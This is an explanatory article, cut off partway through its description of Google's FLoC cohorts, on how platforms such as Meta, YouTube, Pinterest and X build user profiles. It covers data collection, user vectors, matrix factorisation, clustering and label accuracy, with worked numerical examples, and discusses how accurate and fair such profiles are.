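# How platforms profile users with vectors, clusters and social networks, and how accurate and fair the profiles are

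## What a user profile is and how one is built

A user profile is the information a company holds or computes about a person so that its software can treat that person differently from others. Video sites use profiles to pick the next video, shops use them to pick which products to display, and advertisers use them to pick who sees an advertisement. Some profiles are lists of plain statements ("woman, 34, owns a dog"), but many that large platforms now use are lists of numbers.

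*User Modeling and User Profiling*, a survey of the field by Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), traces user profiling to the late 1970s. One of the earliest successes was Grundy, a 1979 program that recommended novels as a librarian might. It assigned each reader to stereotypes, which were predefined sets of characteristics, suggested novels to match, and adjusted the stereotypes as readers responded. Anyone could read Grundy's categories and dispute them. In the late 1990s, online shops used browsing and purchase histories instead, and in the 2010s researchers added data from social networks. Since the later 2010s, almost all the work has relied on deep neural networks, programs that learn their own, usually unnamed, categories from examples.

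### What platforms record

*A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is the most detailed official account of the data used to build profiles. In December 2020 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to describe what they collect. Together, the companies log what people watch and for how long, what they search for, like, share and buy, whom they follow, which device they use and where they are. They reported between five and 135 measures of interaction per service, with an average of 28. Most counted the messages each user sent or received.

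Much of the information in a user profile comes from outside the platform. Advertisers put a pixel, a small piece of the platform's code, on their own websites, and it sends visitors' activity to the platform. Meta's *Privacy Policy* lists four sources of information: people's activity and the information they provide, their friends and other connections, their devices, and outside partners. Meta also collects some information about people who have no account. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would also use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and ads. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) notes that the revised policy covers prompts, responses, requested actions, feedback, and what other people tell the AI about a user.

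The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) guidelines on targeted advertising, *Retningslinjer 8/2020 vedrørende målretning mod brugere af sociale medier* (2021), divide user data into provided, observed and inferred data, according to how the company obtained it. Provided (or stated) data is what a person enters, such as a relationship status. Observed data is what a person provides simply by using a service or device, according to Lexgo's summary of the guidelines, *New EDPB guidelines on targeting of social media users*. Inferred data is what the company works out from the other two kinds.

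Stated, observed and inferred data go wrong in different ways. People misstate their age. An observed click did happen, but it is tied to an account or device that someone else may have been using. An inferred attribute, a trait the system guesses, can be wrong even when every record behind it is right. It can also reveal something the person chose not to share. The FTC found interest categories such as "newlyweds" and "divorce support", which reveal marital status even if the user never stated it. From some companies' answers, FTC staff could not tell which attributes were inferred and which were collected.

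### From signals to action

The work of building and using a profile falls into six steps.

1. Collect signals, as above.
2. Learn a vector. A model turns each history into a user vector, or embedding: a list of numbers that stands for the user, learned so that users who behave alike get similar lists.
3. Form clusters. An algorithm groups users, or items, whose vectors lie close together. Nobody defines these groups in advance. Advertisers more often deal with segments, which have names ("men aged 25 to 54"), and with lookalike audiences, the users whom a platform scores as most similar to a list of people the advertiser supplies.
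4. Add the social graph, the network of users and their follows, friendships or messages. Connected people tend to be alike, a tendency that sociologists call homophily, so a person's friends are evidence about that person. Meta's policy, in the text archived by ConductAtlas, extends to which connections a user interacts with most.
5. Assign attributes such as age, gender, income or interests.
6. Act: rank a feed, choose an advertisement, suggest an account to follow.

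Few systems go through all six, and the order varies. Outsiders can inspect how X, formerly Twitter, does it, because the company publishes code for its main feed. According to X (2026), the system fetches a user's recent engagements and list of followed accounts, and a neural network encodes the user's features and engagement history as a vector. The system then retrieves the posts from across the platform whose vectors are closest to the user's. It also uses the social graph to retrieve recent posts from accounts the user follows. For each retrieved post, a larger model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, clicking, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for blocks, mutes and reports), adds up the results, adjusts the total to vary the authors shown, and sorts the posts.

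This account barely mentions steps 3 and 5. X writes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every signal that a person designed because it seemed relevant. The ranking as described requires only a good estimate of what the user will do with the next post, so the system doesn't need to decide whether the user is a parent, a Catholic or 40 years old.

### How a system measures likeness

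"Close together" has an exact meaning. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers per user, but two are enough to explain it. In this example, Ada's vector is (3, 4), Bo's is (6, 8) and Cem's is (5, 0).

The dot product multiplies two vectors position by position and adds the results. For Ada and Bo it is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and for Ada and Cem it is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. By this measure Ada is more like Bo than like Cem, which seems right, since Bo's vector is Ada's doubled. But longer vectors also produce larger dot products, so Ada's score with Bo is higher than her score with herself, which is only 25.

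Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for Ada, 10 for Bo and 5 for Cem. The cosine for Ada and Bo is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, which means their vectors point in the same direction. For Ada and Cem it is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. A cosine of 0 means the vectors are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

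If a model gives longer vectors to more active users, the dot product, unlike the cosine, favours those users as matches. Designers can avoid choosing between the two measures by first scaling every vector to length 1, which makes them give the same result.

### How to score a label

Suppose a platform labels people as parents when their vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of known parents. Ada and Bo get the label. Cem is also a parent but spends the evenings on chess videos, so Cem does not get it. Eli has no children but buys toys for a niece, so Eli gets the label too. The table shows all ten people in the population, two of whom do not use the platform. Its third column is the ground truth, the trusted record used to check the labels.

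| Person | Has a profile | Is a parent | Labelled "parent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Bo | yes | yes | yes |
| Cem | yes | yes | no |
| Dina | no | yes | no |
| Eli | yes | no | yes |
| Fay | yes | no | no |
| Gus | yes | no | no |
| Hana | yes | no | no |
| Ivo | yes | no | no |
| Jun | no | no | no |

Coverage is the share of the population that has a profile, here eight of ten people, or 80%. The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the trait, here four of ten, or 40%. Precision is the share of labelled people who have the trait. Three people are labelled as parents and two of them are parents, so precision is 67%. Some advertising studies call this figure "accuracy", which can be confusing because elsewhere accuracy usually means the share of all people, labelled or not, whom the system classifies correctly.

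Sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the system finds, here two of the four parents, or 50%. Dina, a parent on whom the platform has no data, counts as a miss. An evaluator who looks only at people with profiles would report two of three, or 67%, so it helps to check which group a study counted. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the trait who get the label, here one of six, or 17%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, 67 / 40, or about 1.7. An advertiser who buys this audience reaches parents about 1.7 times as often as one who picks people at random.

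None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a label. A platform that labels everybody a parent reaches a sensitivity of 100%, but its precision equals the base rate and its lift is 1, so the label gives the advertiser no information. Precision also depends heavily on how common the trait is. If only 100 people in 10,000 have the trait, a system with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate finds 50 of them and mislabels a sixth of the other 9,900, which is 1,650 people. Precision drops to 50 in 1,700, or about 3%, while lift rises to 2.9. A seller could truthfully advertise this label as nearly three times better than chance, even though it is wrong for 97% of the people who carry it.

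Coverage counts profiles regardless of how much they contain. New users may have profiles, but these draw on short histories, which *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an account of user vectors at Meta, notes often lead to worse model performance.

### Platform profiles and broker profiles

A platform profiles its users largely from records it collects itself. Because people log in, it can link their activity on a phone and a laptop to one account. It also soon finds out whether a prediction was right, because it sees what the user does next.

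A data broker collects and sells information on people with whom it has no direct relationship. It assembles profiles from records it buys, such as purchases, and from cookies, small identifiers that websites store in a browser. It must then work out which records belong to the same person, which introduces errors that a platform with logged-in users mostly avoids. Because a cookie identifies a browser, the broker can mistake a family sharing one computer for one person, or one person with three devices for three people. The broker usually sells the results as segments, such as households in a given income band. Membership in a segment is a plain claim about a person or household, so anyone who has the correct information can check it.

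In practice the two kinds of profile mix. Most of the companies in the FTC study that sold advertising also bought data from brokers and others, such as household income, location and interests. They used it to build audiences for advertisers to target, such as pet owners for a pet food company. A few built the broker's data into their own advertising tools and paid the broker a share of the revenue. The companies that took in outside data had the most trouble identifying what data they held. Some could give the FTC only broad categories, while others provided spreadsheets with thousands of attributes.

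### Profiles without statements

People cannot check a vector in this way. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the job platform LinkedIn, points out that the individual dimensions of such vectors generally have no readable meaning, which makes the vectors hard to inspect by hand. Retraining the model also shifts the whole vector space, so the same number may mean something different afterward, and the systems that use the vectors need recalibration or retraining.

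Companies accept this because the vectors are meant for use by other models. Zheng and colleagues report that Meta's content-ranking programs use the vectors alongside other inputs, and that one vector can serve many such programs. The practice extends beyond social media. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) describes vectors learned from 30 to 270 days of activity on the Chinese payment platform Alipay, with a median of about six events a day, and tests them on 50 classification data sets.

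Arora and colleagues propose a substitute that is easier to inspect than a vector, a text profile of about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) that a small language model writes about each member. During training, a larger model reads the profile and predicts which jobs the member will apply for, and the small model receives a reward when the prediction is right. Apart from rules on format and length, the reward depends only on prediction, so a false sentence that helps predict applications is rewarded just as a true one would be.

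### Three separate questions

A profile can be judged by whether it predicts behaviour, whether it is true of the person, and whether its use is fair. It can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Eli's label is false, but it is a good label for the toy shop because Eli may well click on advertisements for toys. Cem's missing label is an error, but it does not harm the platform as long as the platform keeps recommending chess.

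Companies constantly test how well their profiles predict behavior, since their revenue depends on it. Zheng and colleagues judge their vectors by how much the vectors improve the ranking programs' forecasts and by live experiments on users. Neither test involves asking anybody whether a description fits. Companies give much less attention to whether the profiles are true. When reporting to the FTC, several described no process for removing inaccurate data from their advertising systems, and at least one claimed that there was no risk of inaccurate data. People generally had no way to find a wrong inference about themselves, let alone correct it.

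An accurate profile can still be used unfairly. For example, an advertiser can use a correct label to keep a job offer from the people it describes. The EDPB warns that targeting criteria for jobs, housing or credit may make opportunities less visible to certain groups. It refers to research suggesting that this can happen even when no criterion is directly linked to a sensitive category such as ethnic origin or health. A criterion can instead act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a trait it is correlated with, as a postcode can for race. A vector learned from behaviour may contain many proxies, and an auditor can't look them up by name because they are unlabelled.

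## Turning a user's behaviour into a vector

A platform computes each user's vector from records of what people did. Current systems use large neural networks for this, but matrix factorisation, an older and much simpler method, has most of the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Matrix factorisation

Take a table with one row for each user and one column for each item in a shop. A filled cell, r_ui, records how user u responded to item i, for instance 1 for a purchase and 0 for an item that the user saw and passed over. Most cells are empty, because nobody sees more than a sliver of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation gives each user a short vector p_u and each item a short vector q_i, and predicts the response as the dot product of the two. Training looks for the vectors that make this total as small as possible:

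Σ (r_ui − p_u·q_i)² + λ (Σ |p_u|² + Σ |q_i|²)

The first sum adds up the squared prediction errors over the filled cells. The rest is a penalty on long vectors, called regularisation, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could use very large numbers to fit the quirks of a few purchases.

Suppose a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1), a running shoe's is (0.8, 0.0) and a novel's is (0.1, 0.9). The shoe scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.72, and the novel scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the shop recommends the shoe. If the user buys it, r is 1 and the prediction was 0.28 too low. Training moves the user's vector toward the shoe's, in proportion to the error, and shrinks it slightly because of the penalty. Adding 0.5 × 0.28 × (0.8, 0.0) to the user's vector and subtracting 5% of the old vector gives (0.967, 0.095), which raises the shoe's score to 0.77. The shoe's vector moves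 toward the user's in the same way. Over millions of such steps, people who respond similarly to the same items get similar vectors.

The first number doesn't necessarily measure an interest in sport, or the second an interest in reading, because rotating every vector through the same angle would change every number but leave all the scores and lengths the same.

### Two towers

Matrix factorisation learns a table with a separate vector for each user and item, so it has no useful vector for someone who has just joined, and it cannot use other facts such as the device or the time of day. A two-tower model replaces the table with two neural networks. The user tower turns whatever data the platform holds on a user into a vector, and the item tower does the same for an item. The score is still the dot product of the two vectors.

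Training starts from pairs in which a user clicked on an item. The model scores that item against others drawn from the same batch of training data, and adjusts both towers to raise the clicked item's share of the total. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking*, write out a version of this loss, which without one correction term is:

loss = −log [ e^(u·p/τ) / (e^(u·p/τ) + Σ e^(u·n/τ)) ]

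Here u is the user's vector, p is the clicked item's vector, n is the vector of each other item, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. If the user clicked on the shoe and the novel is the only other item, then at τ = 1 the shoe's share is 2.05 / (2.05 + 1.20), or 63%, and the loss is 0.46. At τ = 0.1, its share is 99.6% and the loss is almost zero. The correction term compensates for popular items appearing in batches more often, which would otherwise lower their scores.

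The comparison items are mostly things that other people clicked on, not things the user rejected. The user may never have seen them.

The method is popular because it is fast. A platform can compute all the item vectors in advance, compute one user vector when somebody opens the app, and search for the items with the highest dot products. X uses this method to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The drawback is that it combines information about the user and the item only at the last step. Liu and colleagues at Pinterest therefore feed both vectors, along with context such as how the user has interacted with similar content, into a third network that predicts clicks or purchases. In live tests, the resulting vectors raised the share of ads that people clicked by 1.38% across the platform and cut advertisers' cost per conversion by 1.61%.

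### Reading a history in order

The user tower has to process a history of hundreds or thousands of actions. Many current systems do this with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, and treat actions roughly as a language model treats words.

1. The system turns each action into a vector that combines the item, what the user did with it (liked it, watched 40 seconds) and when.
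2. For each action, the transformer scores how relevant every other action is and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1. Relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. It uses those weights to mix information from the other actions into the vector. A jiu-jitsu video that follows wrestling videos thus gets a different vector from one that follows cookery videos.
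4. Further layers repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. The system condenses the results into one user vector, for instance by averaging them.
6. During training, it predicts what the user did next, compares the prediction with the record and adjusts the whole network.

Designs differ in which actions can draw on which. Some let each action draw only on earlier ones. *TOKENMINDS* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an account of user modelling at YouTube, found that letting every action draw on the whole history instead improved prediction of the next video by 3.8% for long videos and 8.8% for short ones. X's ranking model lets each candidate post draw on the user's history but not on the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others are scored with it.

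Researchers outside the platforms rarely have click records. *SoMeR* (Guo, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors from what users post, when they post it, their profiles and their network links. Training creates an altered copy of each user's posting history by resampling it and adding noise, then moves the vectors for the two versions closer together and those for other users' histories further away. The model also learns to predict which users are connected. Unlike the other models described so far, which learn from matches between users and items, SoMeR learns similarity between users directly.

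### Mosaic at Meta

Zheng and colleagues argue against building a single model of the user. Their Mosaic system has four families of models, each suited to one kind of record. The table gives their examples and each family's effect on one Meta product, measured as the change in normalised entropy. This error measure penalises confident wrong forecasts. If the user clicks, a forecast of 80% adds 0.22 to the underlying loss and a forecast of 10% adds 2.30.

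| Family | What it reads | Example | Vectors | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation-driven | Lists of specific items and categories | Liked sports, shared a food post | 8 | −0.09% |
| Dense-heavy | Counts over several time windows | 12 likes a day, 80% on mobile | about 20 | −0.22% |
| Sequential | Actions in order | MMA, then wrestling, then jiu-jitsu | 6 | −0.12% |
| CoTrain | Records from several products, trained with a copy of the program that will use the vector | Feed vector learned from notification clicks | 3 | −0.15% |

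Each added vector helped less than the one before, because models trained on similar records learn similar things. Zheng and colleagues counter this by penalizing cosine similarity between a new vector and the existing ones. They also train on combined actions, so liking and sharing a post counts as a different outcome from only liking it.

In live experiments, Mosaic raised Meta's main engagement measures by 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.28% on three products. Zheng and colleagues also write that the coverage of signals is uneven across groups of users, most visibly for new ones. They break their results down by product and by predicted action, so the average gain of 0.28% could include a larger gain for heavy users and none for people with little recorded activity.

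### TokenMinds at YouTube

TokenMinds represents each user with one dense vector of 1,152 numbers and 40 short code sequences, which stand for interests the user may pursue next. The sequences are built from codes that YouTube computes from each video's content. A video's codes run from coarse to fine, and TokenMinds keeps the first four. One part of the network computes the dense vector from the user's history. Another part uses the full history to generate the 40 most probable code sequences, and is trained to predict up to 15 of the videos the user watched in the following 24 hours.

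YouTube has run the system on all its traffic for more than nine months. Adding the codes alone raised watch time by 0.13% on the home page and 0.06% on the page where videos play, and adding the dense vector alone raised it by 0.07% and 0.04%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.13% is about five seconds a day. But YouTube was already using an older user model and the codes of videos already watched, so these gains measure what the new system added, not the whole value of profiling.

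Two further tests suggest that the codes contain information the dense vector lacks. When YouTube removed its older user model, "satisfied engagement", which weights engagement by signs of satisfaction after viewing, fell by 0.04% with only the dense vector in place, but didn't measurably fall with both the vector and the codes. Liu and colleagues at YouTube also tested whether the benefit came merely from the larger table of parameters that the codes require, and found that adding the table without the user codes didn't improve click prediction.

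Like Meta's tests, these measure what people do next and not whether a profile is true of them.

### X's published code

X has published far more code than the other two companies but no measured gains. PPC Land (2026) examined the first release, from 20 January 2026, and found that it showed the system's structure but omitted the weights that combine the predicted actions, the trained model and its training data. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, said the release was less transparent than it looked. Earlier published code had revealed explicit preferences, such as one for Elon Musk's posts, whereas any bias in the new system would be in the trained model. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported similar objections.

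The May update added a small trained model and programs that classify posts. It also complicates X's statement that it removed every hand-engineered feature, because Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found an optional step that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence score. When the step runs, it makes a guess for any new account that has no saved one. The code does not show what the system does with the guess. Aras also found that the code relied in 18 places on a shared module that X had left out.

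On 13 August X released more code, making the published total 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing by copied link, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for a report. X explained a day later that the weights apply to one viewer's predicted probabilities and not to counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers had concluded. It added that reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes.

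Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. For these three actions, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.012 = 0.088. For post B, the chances are 4%, 4% and 0.02%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.047 = 0.173. The viewer is less than half as likely to like B and four times as likely to report it, but B scores nearly twice as high because the viewer is also four times as likely to reply, and a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

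Wiedemann's main complaint is that the model has learned to treat whatever provokes a reaction as interesting, and so favours populist and right-wing accounts. The weights are consistent with the first claim, since replies can be angry. They can't settle whether the model favours those accounts, because they are the same for every author, and any political tilt would have to come from the predicted probabilities. The synthetic data X supplied for experiments can't show what the production model learned from real users.

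### What designers choose

The choice between one vector and several depends partly on what the vectors are meant to separate. Mosaic uses about 37 vectors to separate kinds of record. TokenMinds' codes separate interests, as does Pinterest's earlier PinnerSage, which groups a user's past items into clusters. Liu and colleagues at YouTube say that simply giving each user several vectors and training them together often fails, because the vectors tend to drift toward the same interest.

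Updating a user's vector more often takes more computing power and does not always improve predictions. X rebuilds the feed at each request, Mosaic can reuse a vector for up to two hours, and TokenMinds refreshes its output every 24 hours. At Pinterest, Liu and colleagues compute a new vector daily but average it with the old one. Giving the old vector a weight of 0.8 worked best, improving a standard measure of purchase prediction by 0.09%, compared with 0.02% for using the latest vector alone. With that weight, a change in someone's behaviour makes up only 20% of the vector after one day and 79% after a week. This suits a shop, since most tastes are stable, but it works much less well for someone who has just had a miscarriage, because a week later about a fifth of the vector still comes from the time before.

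Averaging vectors across days also requires each number in the vector to keep its meaning when the model is retrained, and often it doesn't. YouTube avoids this problem by training its model continuously. The same history produced vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.990 from one day's model to the next.

Longer histories improve predictions but slow the system down. At Meta, doubling the sequence from 512 to 1,024 actions cut prediction error by 0.21% and throughput by 18%, and doubling it again brought the totals to 0.45% and 33%. Because the live system can only handle short histories, Zheng and colleagues randomly shorten them in training too, so that the model is trained on the lengths it will process in use.

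Combining records from several products saves money and fills gaps in the records. Nearly half of YouTube's users watch both long and short videos. Using a single TokenMinds model for both formats instead of two separate models halved training costs and raised engagement with new videos on the short-video page by 0.33%, although each user's long-video history had to be shortened to make room. Adding each user's last 50 searches raised home-page watch time by a further 0.04%. But users lose the separation between contexts, because a search typed for one purpose also affects what they see elsewhere.

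### New users

The formula for matrix factorisation shows why new users get poor recommendations. A new user has no filled cells, so the error sum is empty and only the penalty is left. The best vector is therefore (0, 0), and every item scores 0. If the user then buys the running shoe, the best user vector becomes (1.08, 0), assuming that λ is 0.1 and the shoe's vector stays fixed. This vector points in the same direction as the shoe's, so the model represents the buyer as more exclusively interested in running than the established customer at (0.9, 0.1), even if the shoe was a present.

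Two-tower models reduce this problem by using other data the platform holds, such as device and location. The gender guess that Aras found for new accounts may serve the same purpose, though the code isn't enough to confirm this. If so, the system treats people most as members of a group when it has the least data on their behaviour.

Long-standing users can have thin records too. Guo and colleagues point out that a small share of users write most social media posts, while the majority post only a few times over long periods. Any vector built from posts will therefore describe most users poorly.

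An overall error figure can hide all this, because active users contribute most of the logged actions. Reporting errors separately by length of history reveals the differences. The names of measures can also mislead. TokenMinds' ten best guesses included the user's next video, at the level of the four-part code, 29% of the time. Its "cold-start" figure was 21%, but in that test a user's history is cut off at an earlier point and the model must predict a random video from the next 24 hours. This measures how well the model predicts from less information, and the users need not be new.

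### Averaged interests and shared accounts

Suppose the runner at (0.9, 0.1) shares an account with a reader at (0.1, 0.9), and the account's vector settles halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The shop also sells a runner's memoir with the vector (0.6, 0.6).

| Item | Runner's score | Reader's score | Shared account's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoe | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Novel | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
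| Runner's memoir | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The memoir ranks first for the account, though it is neither person's first choice. The same happens to one person with two unrelated interests, and the vector alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A sign of averaging is a feed full of compromises like the memoir, with items from each interest ranked low even though the account's history contains plenty of both.

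Separate codes can fix the recommendations in both cases. Liu and colleagues at YouTube compared the codes for 5,000 users with what those users watched over the next day, and found that the codes were about as varied as the viewing. But a shared account would still have one profile that doesn't accurately describe any of its users. If two people who share an account differ in age or gender, any later step that guesses that trait for the account must be wrong about at least one of them.

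A common check on user vectors misses shared accounts. The YouTube researchers split the viewing histories of 1,000 users into odd- and even-numbered videos, computed a vector from each half, and tried to match the two vectors from each user. The correct match was among the ten nearest vectors at least 96% of the time. An account that two people take turns using would pass easily, since each half would include videos watched by both. Comparing vectors from different times of day would be more likely to reveal sharing, though one person's viewing can also differ between morning and evening.

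When the researchers instead split each history into an older and a newer half, the match was still among the nearest ten about 80% of the time. They take this as evidence that the vectors capture lasting preferences. It also means that a vector can come close to identifying a person even without a name attached.

### Feedback from the system's own choices

A recommender learns from users' responses to the items it shows them. Suppose a user would click on one in ten chess videos and one in ten gardening videos, and the system shows 90 chess videos and 10 gardening videos. On average, it will record nine chess clicks and one gardening click. A model that only counts clicks will rate the user's interest in chess as nine times stronger and show even more chess. A model that compares click rates can avoid this error, but ten gardening videos are a small sample. There is a 35% chance that the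 user clicks on none of them, and the system may then stop showing gardening videos and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate.

The problem is worse when people choose less of what they see. Liu and colleagues at YouTube note that the feedback loop is stronger for short videos than for long ones because short videos play one after another without a click to start each one. X counts negative reactions to a post only if the post reached the person through the home feed. According to Antipov, this protects authors from organised mass reporting. It also limits the negative reactions X counts to posts its system selected.

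X has some countermeasures. It halves the score of an author's second post in the feed and reduces the scores of later ones further, to a minimum of 25%. It also reorders posts so that adjacent ones are less alike, and moves some recent posts by little-known authors up to around fifteenth place. These measures add variety, but a platform can't learn from them how a user would have responded to posts the system never picked. To find out, it has to show a small share of items at random and check its predictions on those. Short live experiments are a weak substitute. Most of YouTube's ran for 10 to 14 days, which leaves little time for a slow narrowing of interests to appear.

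### When cosine similarity misleads

Systems that look for similar users often compare their vectors by cosine similarity. But training usually adjusts the scores between users and items, and different sets of vectors can give the same scores with very different cosines between users.

The runner and the reader have a cosine of 0.22, so they look quite different. Multiplying the first number in every user vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every item vector by 10 changes the runner to (9, 0.1), the reader to (1, 0.9), the shoe to (0.08, 0) and the novel to (0.01, 0.9). The runner's score for the shoe is still 9 × 0.08 = 0.72, and every other score is also unchanged. But the cosine between the runner and the reader rises to 0.75, so they now look similar, even though the model's predictions for each of them are the same as before.

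The choice between the two versions depends on the regularisation. The penalty on vector lengths given earlier would rule out the second version, because its user vectors are far longer. Some models instead penalise the size of the predicted scores. That penalty is the same for both versions, so the cosine depends on how training started and proceeded. Even with a length penalty, the cosine depends on the choice of λ and not only on the users. Raising λ shrinks the weaker dimensions first, and in a table with no empty cells, a high enough λ leaves only one dimension, where every cosine between nonzero vectors is 1 or −1.

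Interpreting the cosine between two user vectors requires a baseline. In a check on 2,000 TokenMinds users, randomly dropping a few videos from a person's history produced a vector with an average cosine of 0.993 to the original. The average cosine with a randomly chosen other user was 0.761, so a cosine of that size on YouTube doesn't show that two users are more alike than a random pair.

An engineer can guard against this by reporting how far a pair's cosine exceeds that of random pairs, and by retraining with a different penalty to see whether the same people remain neighbours. The engineer can also compare users by their predicted scores for a fixed set of items. With the shoe and the novel as the set, the runner and the reader have a cosine of 0.34 in both versions, because the rescaling did not change the scores.

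## Grouping users into clusters and audiences

Advertisers can pay to reach groups of people, and clustering algorithms can form these groups from user vectors.

### K-means on six people

The best-known method is k-means. An engineer chooses k, the number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make this total as small as possible:

Σ |x_i − c(i)|²

Here x_i is the vector of user i and c(i) is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm starts with k centres, often k users picked at random. It then alternates between an assign step, which assigns each user to the nearest centre, and an update step, which moves each centre to the average of its users' vectors. Neither step can raise the total, and the algorithm stops when no user changes cluster.

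Take six people and the hours of video they watch each week.

| Person | Cookery | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 0 | 0 |
| Lou | 0 | 1 |
| Mia | 0 | 4 |
| Ned | 5 | 0 |
| Oya | 5 | 1 |
| Pia | 5 | 4 |

Suppose k is 2 and the random start picks Kai and Lou as centres.

1. Assign: Ned is nearer to Kai, while Mia, Oya and Pia are nearer to Lou.
2. Update: the centres move to (2.5, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), and the total is 46.5.
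3. Assign: Lou and Oya are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch.
4. Update: the centres move to (2.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 4), and the total falls to 38.5. Nobody switches after that, so the algorithm stops.

The result separates the two football fans, Mia and Pia, from everyone else. Starting k-means from Kai and Ned instead separates the three people who watch cookery from the three who don't, and gives a lower total of 17.3. Of the 15 possible starting pairs, nine lead to the cookery split and six to the football split. Engineers therefore run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest total. With ten random starts, the chance that all ten lead to the football split is about one in 10,000.

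The clusters also depend on the choice of units, and running the algorithm more times doesn't change that. If the table gave football in half-hours, the football numbers would double, and the totals would be 69.3 for the cookery split and 41.5 for the football split. The algorithm would then select the football split, although nobody's behaviour had changed. The scale of the numbers in a learned vector depends partly on training, so training affects the clusters as well as the cosines.

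### Clusters within one person's history

Clustering can also separate a single user's interests. *PinnerSage* (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020) describes how Pinterest did this with pins, the images that its users save. The system clustered the pins that each user had saved or clicked in the past 90 days, to avoid averaging unrelated interests. In the paper's example, a painting, a pair of shoes and a science-fiction image averaged out to energy-boosting breakfasts.

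Pinterest used Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. Every pin starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the sum of squared distances within clusters. With the six people above, it first joins Kai with Lou and Ned with Oya, and each merger adds 0.5 to the sum. Mia then joins Kai and Lou, and Pia joins Ned and Oya, adding 8.2 each. Merging the last two clusters would add 37.5, so if the limit on what a merger may add is between 8.2 and 37.5, the algorithm stops at the cookery split. The method needs no random start, and the limit determines the number of clusters. At Pinterest, a light user might have three to five clusters and a heavy user 75 to 100.

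PinnerSage represented each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Kai, Lou and Mia watch an average of 1.7 hours of football, though none of them watches exactly that much, and their medoid is Lou. In PinnerSage, the medoid is a real pin, so an engineer can look at it, and the system only has to store the pin's ID.

PinnerSage then gave each pin a weight of e^(−λ × age) and added up the weights in each cluster to score its importance. With λ at 0.01 and age in days, a pin loses half its weight in 69 days. The system sampled up to three clusters, favouring important ones, and recommended pins close to their medoids.

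Pal and colleagues measured the share of a user's later saves and clicks that closely resembled a recommended pin. A single averaged vector raised this share by 28% over a system that used only the user's last pin, k-means with five clusters raised it by 91%, and Ward's method with medoids raised it by 110%. In live tests, PinnerSage raised saves and clicks by 4% on the home feed and 20% in shopping compared with the averaged vector.

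One of Pinterest's later designs, described in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (Fan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), moves the clustering inside the neural network, which learns the item vectors and the recommendations together. It gives every user seven clusters. Letting the number vary between users, which Pal and colleagues had considered an advantage, lowered home-feed saves by 0.12%. The system also retrieves pins for topics that users choose to follow, and only 3.2% of those pins overlapped with those from the clusters. For one user Fan and colleagues examined, the clusters missed an interest in education that a followed topic recovered.

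*UniPinRec* (2026) uses one model both to find candidate pins and to rank them. With this model, users saved 0.95% more pins from Pinterest's suggestions for their boards.

### Google's browsing cohorts

Google tried to build clustering into the web browser. Advertising companies whose content appears on many websites use third-party cookies to follow people from site to site. Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which Google tested in Chrome in 2021, would have replaced these cookies with a number shared by thousands of people with similar browsing. *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, a page by Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's underlying code, explains how the trial worked.

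1. The browser lists the domains visited in the past seven days, counting only sites that load advertising or call FLoC.
2. It turns each domain name into a fixed list of random-looking numbers. Every browser produces the same list for the same domain.
3. It adds the lists up position by position and keeps only the signs, writing 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. This string of bits is the SimHash.
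4. A Google server sorts the hashes by their first bit, then their second, and so on, as long as both halves of a split contain at least 2,000 of the users whose data Google can count.
5. The server numbers the resulting groups and sends the list to all browsers, and each browser looks up its own cohort number.

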